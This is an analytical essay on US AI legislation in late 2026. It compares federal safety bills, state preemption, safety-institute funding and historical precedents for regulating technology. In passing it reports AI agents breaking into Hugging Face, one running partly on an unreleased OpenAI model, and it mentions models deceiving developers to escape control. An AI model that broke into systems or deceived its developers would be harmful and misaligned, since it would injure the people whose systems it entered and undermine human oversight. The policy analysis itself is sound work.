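Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November 2026. They will hold at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and 56 of the 100 Senate seats, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). More than half of voters told an NBC exit poll that AI and data centres were a major factor in their choice. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) puts the share in one exit poll at 56%, and reports that voters passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres.

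The exit poll is weaker evidence of public opinion on advanced AI than it appears. Its question combined AI and data centres, and someone who resents a data centre's effect on local electricity bills may have no opinion about loss of control over AI. A September AP-NORC poll is more relevant. It found that 64% of Americans thought AI was developing "too fast", but it doesn't show what they would give up to slow it down.

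Legislators' own beliefs are harder to establish. More than two dozen of the 435 House members have joined a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which has chairs from both parties. Bernie Sanders told the Senate in December that AI development should count as a national emergency, while House Speaker Mike Johnson has warned against rushed rules. Sponsoring a bill is also a poor guide to belief, because a member risks little by doing so and may expect the bill to fail. A recorded vote on a costly measure would be better evidence. In mid-September, Representative Sam Liccardo said he had not yet seen a serious AI bill reach the floor.

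Three bills now compete: the SAFE AI Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and the FRONTIER Act, which Trahan has been revising. Targeted News Service dates the SAFE AI Act's draft text to 2 December and the MONITOR Act to 3 December. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three for Transformer, a newsletter that favors strong AI laws. In all three, a new regulator in the Commerce Department would oversee the testing of advanced models, and the government could block dangerous ones.

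| Bill | Who tests models | Main requirement | Main sponsors |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | Government evaluators working inside the companies | Models must meet government safety standards | Two Democrats and a Republican |
| MONITOR | Independent organisations | Developers need approval before release | A Democrat |
| FRONTIER (revised) | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards | A Democrat |

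SAFE is the only one that directly addresses how fast AI advances. Under it, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's testing body, could require companies to keep the growth of their models' abilities within set limits and to maintain human oversight of AI research. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let the Center ban fully automated AI research.

But most of SAFE would start 18 months after it became law. If Congress passed it in January 2027, those parts would apply from July 2028. By then, the length of tasks AI can complete would have grown sixfold if it doubled every seven months, or 23-fold if it doubled every four. The AI Futures Project expects AI to surpass the best human AI researchers in 2027. If it is right, the limits on automated research would take effect after that research had already been automated. The Commerce Secretary's emergency power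 to halt a model would begin almost immediately, but until the other parts applied, an official would have to notice the danger without the routine tests meant to reveal it.

Some of the 18 months looks necessary, because the government would have to hire evaluators and write standards that do not exist. But other bills set shorter deadlines. The AI Kill Switch Act, for example, would give the Department of Homeland Security 90 days to write rules requiring companies to keep the ability to shut down their systems, although a shutdown mechanism is easier to specify than a safe model.

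The treatment of state laws has changed more than anything else in these bills. The June draft would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The July version of the FRONTIER Act would still have barred states from adding their own rules on transparency, audits and incident reporting. Trahan's revision of 19 November would override only weaker state laws, and neither SAFE nor MONITOR overrides stronger ones. The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) describes SAFE as a minimum standard that states can exceed.

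The election seems to explain this change better than the break-ins do. The July bill came after the Hugging Face disclosure and still restricted the states, and the restriction disappeared only after the Democrats won. Obernolte has not put his name to the revision.

Winning Congress doesn't guarantee a law either. President Trump prefers "self-policing" and could veto a bill, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. If every member voted and all the Democrats supported an override, they would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. AP found no clear consensus on which core ideas could make it into a final bill.

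### What the government can do about a dangerous model now

Accounts differ widely on what officials could do if a company told the White House next week that it was about to release a model the government's own testers considered dangerous.

Governments had little formal power to act. The June order and the September accord are voluntary, and Tam notes that the proposals for mandatory testing and shutdown are not yet law. The sponsors of all three December bills evidently think the government needs a new power to block models.

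Other accounts suggest that the government already has a fair amount of power. Hashim and colleagues write that MONITOR's licensing system would in effect formalise the administration's current approach, which suggests that developers already wait for permission. In October, Hashim (2026) wrote in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that a draft bill Anthropic had circulated would arguably make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is today. This implies that the government already has some legal means of stopping one.

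Export control is one such means. Around the start of July, the administration lifted export controls on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, ending what Lau and colleagues call a standoff. Export controls restrict supply to foreigners, and American rules can treat giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country as an export. A company with customers and engineers from all over the world could hardly release a model normally under them, even if it could still sell to Americans.

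These accounts are consistent if the government has leverage over developers but no general right to approve models. A developer that depends on federal contracts and foreign customers has good reason to treat a voluntary review as compulsory. This leverage can work quickly, but it depends on what the current president wants. At the end of July the administration had shared its draft testing standards with the companies but not with the public, so outsiders could not tell which results would count as too dangerous. The same secrecy would make it hard to tell a safety decision from political punishment, which both Amodei and Dickinson worry about.

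Leverage over releases would also not have prevented the July breach, because the agent ran partly on a model OpenAI had not released. Under SAFE, models would be tested before companies use them internally as well as before release, while MONITOR's approval, as Hashim and colleagues describe it, applies to release.

### What the rules leave out

In the spring of 2026, a researcher tried to measure how well 21 governance instruments covered 29 kinds of risk. The instruments included the EU's AI Act, the Bletchley Declaration (which governments signed at the 2023 summit), an American standards body's risk framework and several companies' safety policies. For each risk, an instrument scored 0 if it did not address the risk, 1 if it mentioned the risk, 2 if it included some measures to reduce the risk, and 3 if it also included a way to enforce those measures.

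The 609 scores averaged 0.64. After the researcher grouped the risks into eight categories, nearly nine in ten combinations of instrument and category showed that the instrument at most mentioned the risks, and only 2% had measures with enforcement. The instruments scored highest on keeping AI systems aligned and under control, with an average of just 1.04, and lowest on economic and social risks. The safety policies of Anthropic and Google DeepMind scored 2.3 on alignment and control, compared with 1.3 for the AI Act. On economic risks, the two companies' policies scored 0.3 and 0.0.

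The average exaggerates the gap. If one enforceable law scored 3 on a risk and the other 20 instruments scored 0, the average would be 3 ÷ 21, or 0.14, even though that law would cover everyone living under it. A fairer test would use the best score that applies in each country. The scale also puts a statute with penalties only one point above a promise that a company can withdraw, and it gives little weight to the general law on negligence and fraud that Dickinson relies on. One researcher assigned the scores but published the reasoning for others to check. The laws and bills of the second half of 2026 came too late to be included.

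The finding about economic risks probably holds despite these objections, because the legislative record supports it. The three leading federal bills are about safety. On jobs, Congress has a proposal from Senator Warner for a fund to support retraining and help employers keep staff, and a bill from Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, to set up a commission on the economy of the future. A commission is a sensible start if the labour market changes slowly, but none of these measures would help a treasury whose wage-tax receipts had just fallen.

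Bills that address a risk can still define it too narrowly. The AI Kill Switch Act applies to systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and that earned at least $500 million from outside customers in the previous year. An incident counts only if it happens outside "red-teaming or other structured testing". Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face breach began inside such a test and involved an unreleased model. The bill, introduced two days after OpenAI's admission, might therefore not have covered the event that prompted it.

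The exception has a reasonable purpose. Developers should try to provoke dangerous behaviour in tests, and they would test less if every time they succeeded counted as an incident. But the drafters could have excluded only tests that stay contained, and the rule would then have covered the breach.

The FRONTIER Act has a similar problem with gradual harm. Like the state laws, it covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used for later substantial modifications (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026). The July text defines a catastrophic risk as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, "arising from a single incident" (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, *The FRONTIER Act*, 2026). A model that helped thousands of separate criminals steal a total of $2 billion would not obviously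 qualify.

The June draft had no single-incident condition, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Unlike the California and New York laws, the draft counted some safety incidents that had not yet harmed anyone, but left out cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape control. These differences affect which incidents an agency hears about.

A definition can also be too broad. One criterion in the Sanders and Casar bill to ban superintelligence is the ability to get into secured systems without authorisation. The agents that broke into Hugging Face have arguably shown that ability already. If meeting one criterion were enough, a ban meant for future systems would also cover some that already exist.

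General law covers some of what the new rules miss. California's attorney general is suing OpenAI over the Hugging Face attacks, which supports Dickinson's view that courts can act without an AI statute. But general law can also hinder efforts to slow AI development. Crowell & Moring report that plaintiffs have filed antitrust suits accusing AI companies of coordinating such a slowdown. If the suits succeed, a voluntary pause among competitors may be illegal unless Congress permits it.

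### Safety institutes' budgets and staff

Governments need staff to apply even well-drafted rules. Eleven governments and other bodies belong to the international network of AI safety institutes. Galdon Clavell and Magaard put the average institute's yearly budget at $10 million and its staff at a few dozen, but they give no source for these figures. The average must also hide large differences, such as the gap between the British institute and its smaller American counterpart.

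Taken at face value, the figures imply that the institutes received a total of about $110 million a year. That is little more than the computing cost at which the AI Kill Switch Act would start to cover a single model. By Wachter and Wachter's count, the five largest American technology firms invested $380 billion in 2025, or about $3,500 for every dollar the institutes received.

The second comparison is a limited guide to whether an institute has enough money, because most of the $380 billion paid for data centres. An institute doesn't need to match that spending, but it must be able to afford the people and computing power to do its job. A budget of $10 million for 40 staff is $250,000 per person, which has to cover salaries, offices and computing. AI companies compete for the same specialists and can usually pay them more.

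SAFE would require considerably more people. If the government put ten evaluators in each of the six companies that signed the accord, it would need 60, which is more than the whole staff of an institute with a few dozen. At $250,000 each, they would cost $15 million a year, which Congress could easily find. It would be harder to hire 60 people who can understand an unreleased frontier model and to keep them when the companies offer them jobs. The 18 months of lead time will help only if recruitment starts at the beginning.

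## How earlier technologies were governed

The shortage of people who can inspect a frontier model has a precedent. When the US Congress introduced the first federal boiler inspectors in 1838, hardly anyone understood why boilers exploded. The history of older technologies can help test some common claims about governing AI, such as that law only ever follows disaster or that early rules stifle useful inventions, but it cannot settle how AI should be governed.

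The table below gives the main dates for nine technologies. A rule counts as effective if people had to obey it and it changed what they did, which is partly a matter of judgement.

| Technology | First wide use | First serious warning | First effective binding rule | What triggered the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steamboat boilers (US) | 1820s | 1824, a fatal explosion in New York harbour | 1852 act | A run of deadly explosions |
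| Medicines (US) | 19th century | 1879, the first of nearly 100 food and drug bills | 1938 act | More than 100 deaths from an untested medicine |
| Aircraft (US) | 1920s | Early 1920s, public doubts about safety | 1926 act | The industry asked for it |
| Recombinant DNA (US) | 1970s | 1973–74, scientists' letters | 1976 guidelines | The scientists' own concern |
| Ozone-depleting chemicals | 1930s | 1974, a scientific paper | 1987 treaty | Research, then the ozone hole |
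| Nuclear weapons | 1945 | 1945 | 1970 treaty | Fear that more countries would get them |
| Internet platforms (EU) | 2000s | 2010s | 2022 act (effect still unclear) | Accumulated complaints |
| Nuclear power (US) | 1970s | 1950s | 1954 act | The government already controlled nuclear materials |
| Genetically modified crops (EU) | 1990s, mostly outside Europe | 1970s | 1990 directive | Precaution |

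The delays between warning and rule depend heavily on which rules count. For medicines, the delay was 59 years, or 27 if the weak act of 1906 counts. For ozone, it was 13 years, or four if the 1978 American ban on most aerosol uses counts.

### Steamboat boilers

One historian estimates that steamboat explosions killed about 3,270 Americans between 1816 and 1848. Alabama began requiring inspections in 1826 and several states copied it, but each law applied only to travel within its own state. Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion* calls these laws virtually ineffective.

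Congress responded to steamboat explosions one at a time. After an explosion on the *Aetna* killed 13 people in New York harbour in 1824, a bill on high-pressure boilers failed in the House. After another on the *Helen McGregor* killed about 60 near Memphis in 1830, the House ordered an investigation but passed no rule. The Treasury paid the Franklin Institute, a scientific society in Philadelphia, to find out why boilers burst. Its researchers blew some up in a quarry and disproved the popular theory that water inside a boiler turned into explosive hydrogen.

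In April 1838 the steamboat *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati, killing 151 people. Within three months the U.S. Congress passed the *Act to provide for the better security of the lives of passengers*, which required every boiler to be inspected twice a year but gave the inspectors no test to apply. The boat's owner paid them $5 per inspection. The act also presumed that the owner had been negligent whenever a boiler burst, which is one of the remedies Dickinson suggests for self-driving cars. Few victims sued, partly because many owners had too little money to be worth suing.

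The second act, passed in August 1852, put the inspectors on the government's payroll and set out their duties. They had to test each boiler once a year by filling it with water at one and a half times its permitted working pressure. They also licensed engineers and pilots. Congress gave the main western river ports four months to comply and all other ports six.

Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi (1994), in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, found that the first act had no detectable effect on the western rivers and the second had a large one. Multiplying their explosion rates by the traffic gives 47 explosions between 1853 and 1860, compared with about 131 if the earlier pattern had continued. Better pumps and gauges, which spread in the years just before the second act, may explain part of the difference.

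Their data also show that steamboats were becoming safer before any effective law, with explosions per mile travelled falling by about 90% between 1825 and 1852. But traffic grew fortyfold, so the number of explosions rose from 4 a year to 16. Total harm from AI could easily grow in the same way, even if each use becomes safer.

The trigger for the second act is less certain than popular accounts suggest. *Steamboat Act of 1852*, an encyclopedia entry, mentions seven explosions that killed more than 700 people in the eight months before the act. Data from Langlois and colleagues imply about 240 deaths on the western rivers in all of 1852, so either most of the 700 died elsewhere or the entry's figure is too high.

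Langlois and colleagues suggest that federal research may have improved boiler safety more than federal rules did. The Franklin Institute's report reached few people at first, in a separate printing of only 500 copies, but in 1849 the Patent Office printed 10,000 copies of a study that summarised it. The failure of the first act also supports their view, since ordering inspections achieved little until inspectors had a test that could detect a weak boiler. AI inspectors today still largely lack a comparable test for unsafe systems.

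### Medicines

American medicines law advanced in three steps. Each time a scandal pushed through a bill that somebody had already been working on.

Legislators had proposed nearly 100 food and drug bills by 1906, when Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle* disgusted the public with its account of meat-packing. President Theodore Roosevelt signed the Food and Drugs Act that June. The act punished false labels but did not require anyone to show that a medicine was safe.

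In 1937 the S.E. Massengill Company of Tennessee wanted to sell sulfanilamide, an effective drug against infections, as a liquid. Its chemist dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, normally used as antifreeze. *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981) recounts that the company tested the mixture for flavour, appearance and fragrance, then sent out 633 shipments. More than 100 people died, many of them children with sore throats.

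Selling the poison had been legal. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could seize it only because the company had called it an "elixir", which falsely implied that it contained alcohol. If the label had said "solution", the agency would have had no power to recover it. Almost all of the FDA's 239 inspectors and chemists joined the search, and they recovered all but about six of the 240 gallons.

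A bill to replace the 1906 act had been stuck in Congress for five years, according to the FDA's *Part II*, a chapter of the agency's history. President Franklin Roosevelt signed it in June 1938, about eight months after the first reports of deaths. From then on, manufacturers had to show that a new drug was safe before selling it.

The third step followed the thalidomide disaster. Pregnant women in Europe and elsewhere took this sedative for morning sickness, and it caused more than 10,000 birth defects worldwide, according to the Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)*. In the United States, FDA medical officer Frances Kelsey had refused to approve it because the safety data were poor. The 1938 act had therefore prevented most of the American harm, but the manufacturer had sent the drug to 1,200 American doctors, and 17 affected babies were born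 in the country.

Senator Estes Kefauver began holding hearings in 1959, and FDA's *Kefauver-Harris Amendments Revolutionized Drug Development* notes that he was mainly interested in high prices and misleading advertisements. After thalidomide, he added safety provisions that the FDA had drafted, and both chambers passed the bill unanimously in October 1962. Its best-known requirement, that manufacturers prove their drugs work, had little to do with thalidomide, which was an effective sedative. The disaster determined when Congress acted, but much of the law came from an earlier debate about other issues.

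Since the 1970s, some economists have argued that the 1962 law's requirement to prove effectiveness delays useful drugs and that patients die as a result, though it is hard to identify which patients died because a medicine they needed was still in trials.

### Aircraft

The aviation industry asked for regulation because its leaders believed that aircraft could not reach their commercial potential unless the federal government improved safety, according to the FAA's *A Brief History of the Federal Aviation Administration*. Opponents distrusted federal interference or wanted to leave the matter to the states. A board appointed by President Calvin Coolidge sided with the industry, according to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission. Under the Air Commerce Act of May 1926, the Commerce Department licensed pilots, certified aircraft and investigated accidents.

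Aviation's leaders had good commercial reasons to ask for rules. An airline could lose its aircraft, its crew and its customers' confidence in a crash, and frightened passengers would also avoid its competitors. A company that develops AI can lose much less when a stranger uses its model to attack a hospital. This difference weakens the comparison behind Amodei's proposal to certify AI models the way the government certifies aircraft, although he and other AI company heads have also asked for rules.

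Congress still reformed the system only after a disaster. In June 1956 two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon, killing all 128 people on board. Both pilots were flying under rules that relied on them to see other aircraft. A House subcommittee had begun hearings on air traffic control and the arrival of commercial jets before the collision (FAA 2022). Two more collisions, both between airliners and military jets, followed in the spring of 1958. Congress passed the Federal Aviation Act that August, and the new agency's first head took office in November.

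The Federal Aviation Act became law 26 months after the 1956 midair collision over the Grand Canyon, even though Congress was already studying the problem, the deaths were indisputable and the industry accepted regulation. Legislators who count on passing a law quickly after an AI disaster may be too optimistic.

### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different species and copy it inside bacteria. Some worried that a bacterium carrying genes from, say, a tumour virus might escape and infect people. In July 1974 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments. As far as anyone knows, laboratories complied.

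In February 1975, about 140 people met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, to decide how research that combined DNA from different organisms could resume. They agreed to match precautions to the estimated danger. Riskier experiments would need better-sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could barely survive outside them, and scientists would not do the most dangerous experiments. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of this research in the United States, turned the agreement into guidelines in June 1976. A laboratory that broke them could lose its grants.

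The NIH began to relax the guidelines within three years, after further research suggested that the danger was smaller than people had feared. This is a rare example of strict early rules loosening as evidence came in, which is how Bengio, Hinton and their co-authors wanted AI rules to work. It helped that the NIH, as a funding agency, could revise its own conditions without a new law from Congress.

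The NIH guidelines did not bind private companies, and the organisers of the Asilomar conference kept biological weapons off the agenda. The Soviet Union later used genetic engineering in a secret weapons programme. The benefit of the guidelines is also hard to measure. Nobody has traced an epidemic to a recombinant organism, but that could be because the precautions worked or because the experiments were never very dangerous.

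### Ozone-depleting chemicals

Manufacturers began using chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators in the 1930s and later used them in spray cans. In June 1974, before anyone had observed CFCs damaging the ozone layer, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland published a prediction that these gases would drift into the stratosphere and release chlorine. The chlorine would destroy ozone, which protects life from ultraviolet light.

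American consumers bought fewer aerosols, and in 1978 the government banned CFCs from most of them. Replacing the CFCs was cheap because other gases or a simple pump could do the same job. CFCs were harder to replace in refrigerators, air conditioners and industrial solvents, so companies kept using them there.

In May 1985 British scientists reported that much of the ozone over Antarctica was disappearing every spring. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, before scientists had proved that CFCs had caused the hole, and promised to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s. Later amendments turned the cuts into a ban and set up a fund to help poorer countries comply. Members also had to restrict trade in the chemicals with countries that stayed out, which gave those countries a reason to join.

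DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, had argued for years that the science was too uncertain to justify limits. It accepted the case for international limits in 1986, when it was researching substitutes it could sell. Concern for the ozone layer may have influenced the company, but limits would also help create a market for the more expensive substitutes.

Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol before they had conclusive proof that CFCs were damaging the ozone layer, though 13 years after scientists first warned of the danger. CFCs stay in the atmosphere for decades, so scientists do not expect the ozone over Antarctica to recover until about the 2060s.

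### Nuclear weapons and internet platforms

The United States proposed international control of atomic energy in 1946, less than a year after it bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but the Soviet Union rejected the plan. The Non-Proliferation Treaty did not take effect until 1970. Nine countries now have nuclear weapons, far fewer than many people feared in the 1960s. Käte Hamburger Kolleg Aachen's *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory for the regulation* points out that governments adopted the instruments that enough of them would accept, not the most foolproof ones. It also warns that history "does not provide blueprints", but a treaty on AI would probably be a similar compromise.

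In 1996 the US Congress protected websites from most liability for what their users post, which helped internet platforms grow. Billions of people were already using them by 2022, when the EU adopted its Digital Services Act, which requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create. No single catastrophe had forced lawmakers to act sooner, and researchers still disagree about basic questions, such as how much social media harms teenagers' mental health. Gradual effects of AI on work or political opinion may be just as hard to prove.

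### Rules that may have held technologies back

Societies sometimes turn down valuable technologies. The research group AI Impacts looks for such cases in its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, which defines them as situations where someone could have expected to gain substantially from a technology but did not pursue it, because of concerns about harm that would not directly affect them. One example is geoengineering, or deliberately cooling the planet, which the group's *Incentivized technologies not pursued* values at between $1 trillion and $10 trillion a year by mid-century. The group's *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* draws on further case studies of nuclear power and of human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine.

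These cases count against the claim that nobody can hold back a profitable technology. They don't show that holding back was wise, because running a challenge trial might have brought a vaccine sooner. Geoengineering is also a weak comparison with AI, since most of its value would go to the world at large, while an AI company can charge its customers.

American nuclear power is the favourite example of people who fear overregulation. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 required a licence for private reactors before any existed. Construction boomed in the 1960s and early 1970s and then collapsed. Utilities later cancelled every reactor they ordered between 1974 and 1978. Winter and Bullock claim that overregulation of nuclear power prolonged air pollution and caused deaths.

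Regulation added to the cost of nuclear plants. Regulators changed their requirements during construction, especially after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, so builders had to redo finished work. The delays also added interest charges. At an interest rate of 10%, a plant that has already cost $1 billion costs another $331 million if it stands idle for three years.

But many of the cancellations came before Three Mile Island. Electricity demand had grown by about 7% a year until the 1973 oil crisis and then slowed sharply, so utilities no longer needed all the plants they had ordered. Two recent reactors at Vogtle in Georgia used a newer licensing process meant to settle safety questions before construction. They still finished about seven years late and cost around $35 billion instead of the planned $14 billion, largely because of design and construction problems.

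Changing rules therefore look like one important cause among several. If they account for a third of the unbuilt reactors, they account for only about a third of the deaths those reactors would have prevented.

The European dispute over genetically modified (GM) crops is easier to analyse, because different parts of the market faced different rules. A 1990 EU directive, adopted several years before farmers planted GM crops on a large scale, required approval before anyone released a modified organism. A World Trade Organization panel later found that the EU had in effect stopped approving GM products between June 1999 and August 2003. Since 2015, EU member governments have been able to ban the cultivation of even approved GM crops, and more than half have done so.

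Public preference also mattered. In the late 1990s, supermarkets removed legal GM ingredients because customers objected to them. Yet Europe imports millions of tonnes of GM soya a year to feed animals, and meat from those animals needs no GM label. Spain allows an insect-resistant GM maize, and farmers there have planted it on up to a third of their maize fields. Regulation therefore seems to have prevented many European farmers from growing GM crops, while objections from shoppers led retailers to stop selling foods that contained them.

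AI may be less vulnerable to this kind of rejection. GM crops mostly benefited farmers and seed companies, whereas hundreds of millions of people have chosen to use chatbots. A nuclear plant also takes years to build before it earns anything, so a delay can ruin it, while an AI company can sell a new model almost immediately. Detailed rules could still keep AI out of some places, such as hospitals, if approval costs more than the product would earn there.

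### What distinguished early action from late

The next table compares the five main cases on four features that might explain why governments acted early or late.

| Case | Visible deaths first | Few producers | Scientists warned first | Cheap, safer substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steamboats, 1852 | Yes | No | No | Better pumps and gauges |
| Medicines, 1938 | Yes | No | Partly | The same drug in tablets |
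| Aircraft, 1926 | Yes | Fairly few | No | No |
| Recombinant DNA, 1976 | No | Few laboratories | Yes | Weakened bacteria |
| CFCs, 1987 | No | Yes | Yes | For some uses |
| Advanced AI, 2026 | Few, often disputed | For the best models | Yes | For some uses |

In the two cases where a rule came before visible deaths, scientists gave the first warning and relatively few organisations had to change. That is suggestive, but five cases are too few to tell which of the four features mattered. Aviation fits neither pattern, because the industry wanted the rule.

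The deaths from Elixir Sulfanilamide were easy to see because they occurred within about three weeks, with the same unusual symptoms, and left labelled bottles behind. AI rarely leaves evidence like that. Companion chatbots were an exception, and California passed a law on them in 2025 after parents had blamed them for their teenagers' suicides. The break-ins of 2026 were visible but killed nobody, and the harm is almost invisible when a welfare model overlooks a child.

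Only a handful of companies develop the most capable AI models, which makes them easier to regulate than thousands of steamboat owners. But CFC production required chemical plants that competitors could not copy within months. Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that public AI models catch up with the best ones in that time. A rule for the leading companies might therefore not contain a dangerous ability for long.

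Like Berg and Rowland, Bengio and Hinton warned about their own field or a neighbouring one before the harm was obvious. However, Berg and his colleagues could themselves stop the experiments they warned about, and the NIH could withhold money from anyone who refused. Most researchers who warn about AI do not control the companies that build it. Other scientists could test Molina and Rowland's prediction by measuring gases in the stratosphere, and within a few years they had found much of the chemistry it required. Nobody has an equally good test for predictions of losing control over AI.

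Banning CFCs from aerosols cost consumers very little because spray cans work just as well without them. Dangerous AI abilities are harder to replace because they are often the useful ones, as with Mythos Preview's skill at finding software flaws. A hospital can write appointment letters with a model that can't hack, but nobody has a harmless substitute for the hacking model itself.

*Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a report for the research organisation RAND, compares AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering, and concludes that different kinds of AI suit different models of governance. If AI could do serious, widespread harm, takes substantial resources to acquire and use, and depends on physical assets that governments can monitor, it may suit an international structure like the one for nuclear technology. AI with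 minimal risks may suit the lighter governance used for the internet. The governance of genetic engineering might be a better guide for AI that is both accessible and very risky.

He also advises caution about copying how encryption was governed. The US government tried to restrict exports of strong encryption in the 1990s but had abandoned most of the controls by 2000. Programmers abroad could write the same software, and American companies were losing sales.

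A frontier model can move between Vermeer's categories within a few years. It fits the nuclear category as long as training it requires a large data centre, but it becomes both accessible and risky once somebody publishes its weights or the same ability becomes cheap to train. A nuclear-style agreement could therefore be out of date by the time governments ratify it. The Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect 25 years after the first bomb, but enriched uranium did not become several times cheaper each year during that period.

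### How far these cases can be trusted

People remember technologies that caused disasters or that somebody famously saved or ruined, but hardly anyone writes about warnings that came to nothing. Suppose critics call 100 new technologies dangerous and are right about 20 of them. If historians write about all 20 but only 5 of the other 80, the critics will seem to have been right in 20 of 25 cases, or 80% of the time, instead of 20%. Opponents of regulation can make the same mistake by collecting only cases like nuclear power. The table at the start of this section also has this weakness because it consists of famous cases.

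A better test would start with a list of technologies made before anyone knew how they would turn out, such as everything a newspaper called revolutionary in 1950. Researchers could then record which ones caused serious harm, which ones governments regulated early, and what the rules cost. Without such a list, these cases can show that something is possible, such as agreeing on a treaty before there is proof of harm, but they are a poor guide to how often it happens.

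A delay between a technology and its law is not harmful in itself. Steamboats became much safer per mile while Congress did almost nothing. The 1838 steamboat safety law, passed 14 years before the stronger 1852 law, had no usable test and did no measurable good. Delay is most dangerous when harm is growing faster than people learn to prevent it, or when the harm is permanent.

Catching up after a disaster also assumes that people can survive the disaster and undo its cause. The FDA recovered nearly all of the elixir in 1937 because it existed in physical bottles, which nobody could copy. History contains only technologies that humanity survived, so a clean record is weak evidence about the chance of a fatal one. Near misses are better evidence because people survive to report them. In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported American missiles that did not exist, and the officer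 on duty, Stanislav Petrov, decided that it was a false alarm. Any claim that governments learned to manage nuclear weapons should account for that incident.

Luck also helped with ozone. Paul Crutzen, who shared the 1995 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Molina and Rowland, said in his Nobel lecture that industry might have developed similar compounds based on bromine, which destroys ozone far more efficiently than chlorine. An ozone hole could then have appeared everywhere and in every season during the 1970s, probably before chemists knew enough to explain it. The hole was discovered 11 years after Molina and Rowland's paper partly because manufacturers had chosen chlorine compounds decades earlier for other reasons.

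## Why politics might underweight or overweight large effects

Congress gave boiler inspectors a usable test only after a long run of explosions, and it made companies show that a new medicine was safe only after more than 100 deaths. Psychologists and political scientists have several explanations for delays like these, and others for the opposite mistake, in which a government does too much about a danger that frightens people.

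### Voters who reward relief but not preparation

Politicians who want to be re-elected have little reason to spend money on things that win no votes. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) matched federal disaster spending in about 3,100 American counties with those counties' votes in the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They compared each county with itself across elections and adjusted for nationwide swings, so the results do not simply reflect some counties always voting Republican or flooding often.

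When disaster relief spending in a county rose from $1 to $10 per person in the three years before an election, the president's party gained about 0.77 percentage points there. At that rate, each extra vote cost about $27,000. Spending on preparation, such as flood defences and hurricane planning, had no detectable effect on the vote.

Yet disaster preparation seems to have been worth far more than it cost. Healy and Malhotra estimate that each dollar spent on it prevented $7.37 of damage in a single four-year election cycle. They put the total value at about $15 when they count the damage prevented in all future cycles and allow for interest and wear. Between 1985 and 2004, the federal government spent an average of $195 million a year on preparation and $3.05 billion on relief.

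The $15 is a rough figure. Given the margin of error, the $7.37 could plausibly be anything from about $1.60 to $13. The estimate is also an average over projects that governments chose to fund, and the best project they turned down might have prevented less damage.

Voters may reward relief more than preparation because they notice a cheque more than a flood wall. The detailed results fit this explanation better than the more obvious one, that voters are short-sighted. Voters rewarded relief only when it went directly to individuals, such as farmers who had lost crops. Relief that helped a whole area, such as clearing debris, won no detectable votes. Preparation went unrewarded even when a project started and finished within one presidential term, so the problem is not just that a later president gets the credit.

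The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* disputes the common view that voters care more about relief, and suggests that legislators misjudge what the public wants. If so, better polling might help. But people can approve of flood defences without considering them when they vote.

If Healy and Malhotra's findings apply to AI, politicians will prefer paying displaced workers to funding inspectors and better statistics. There is little sign of this so far, since the leading federal bills are about testing models. The American testing body receives about a tenth of its British counterpart's funding, but voters' preferences could explain that gap only if British voters valued preparation much more than American voters do.

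### Misjudging exponential growth

In a 1975 experiment, the psychologists Wagenaar and Sagaria showed people the start of a fast-growing series, such as 3, 7, 20, 55, 148, and asked them to continue it. Five steps later, this series should reach about 22,000. Teichman and Zamir (2022) report that 90% of participants gave answers less than half the correct value, and two-thirds gave answers less than a tenth of it.

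A follow-up paper from 1978, *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data*, describes the error with a simple formula. If the true series multiplies by *e*^*b* at each step, people continue it as though it multiplied by roughly *e*^(*βb*), where *β* is typically below 0.2. In the example, *b* is 1, so the series really multiplies by 2.72 each time. With a *β* of 0.2, people multiply by only 1.22 and reach

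148 × 1.22⁵ ≈ 400.

The 1975 experiment is not very strong evidence. Hamann (2022), in *On getting it right by being wrong*, argues that it was flawed and that researchers kept citing it anyway. But other experiments have found the same bias. Lammers, Crusius and Gast (2020), in *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, surveyed Americans in March 2020, when coronavirus cases were doubling every three days. Participants underestimated the growth over the previous five days by 46%.

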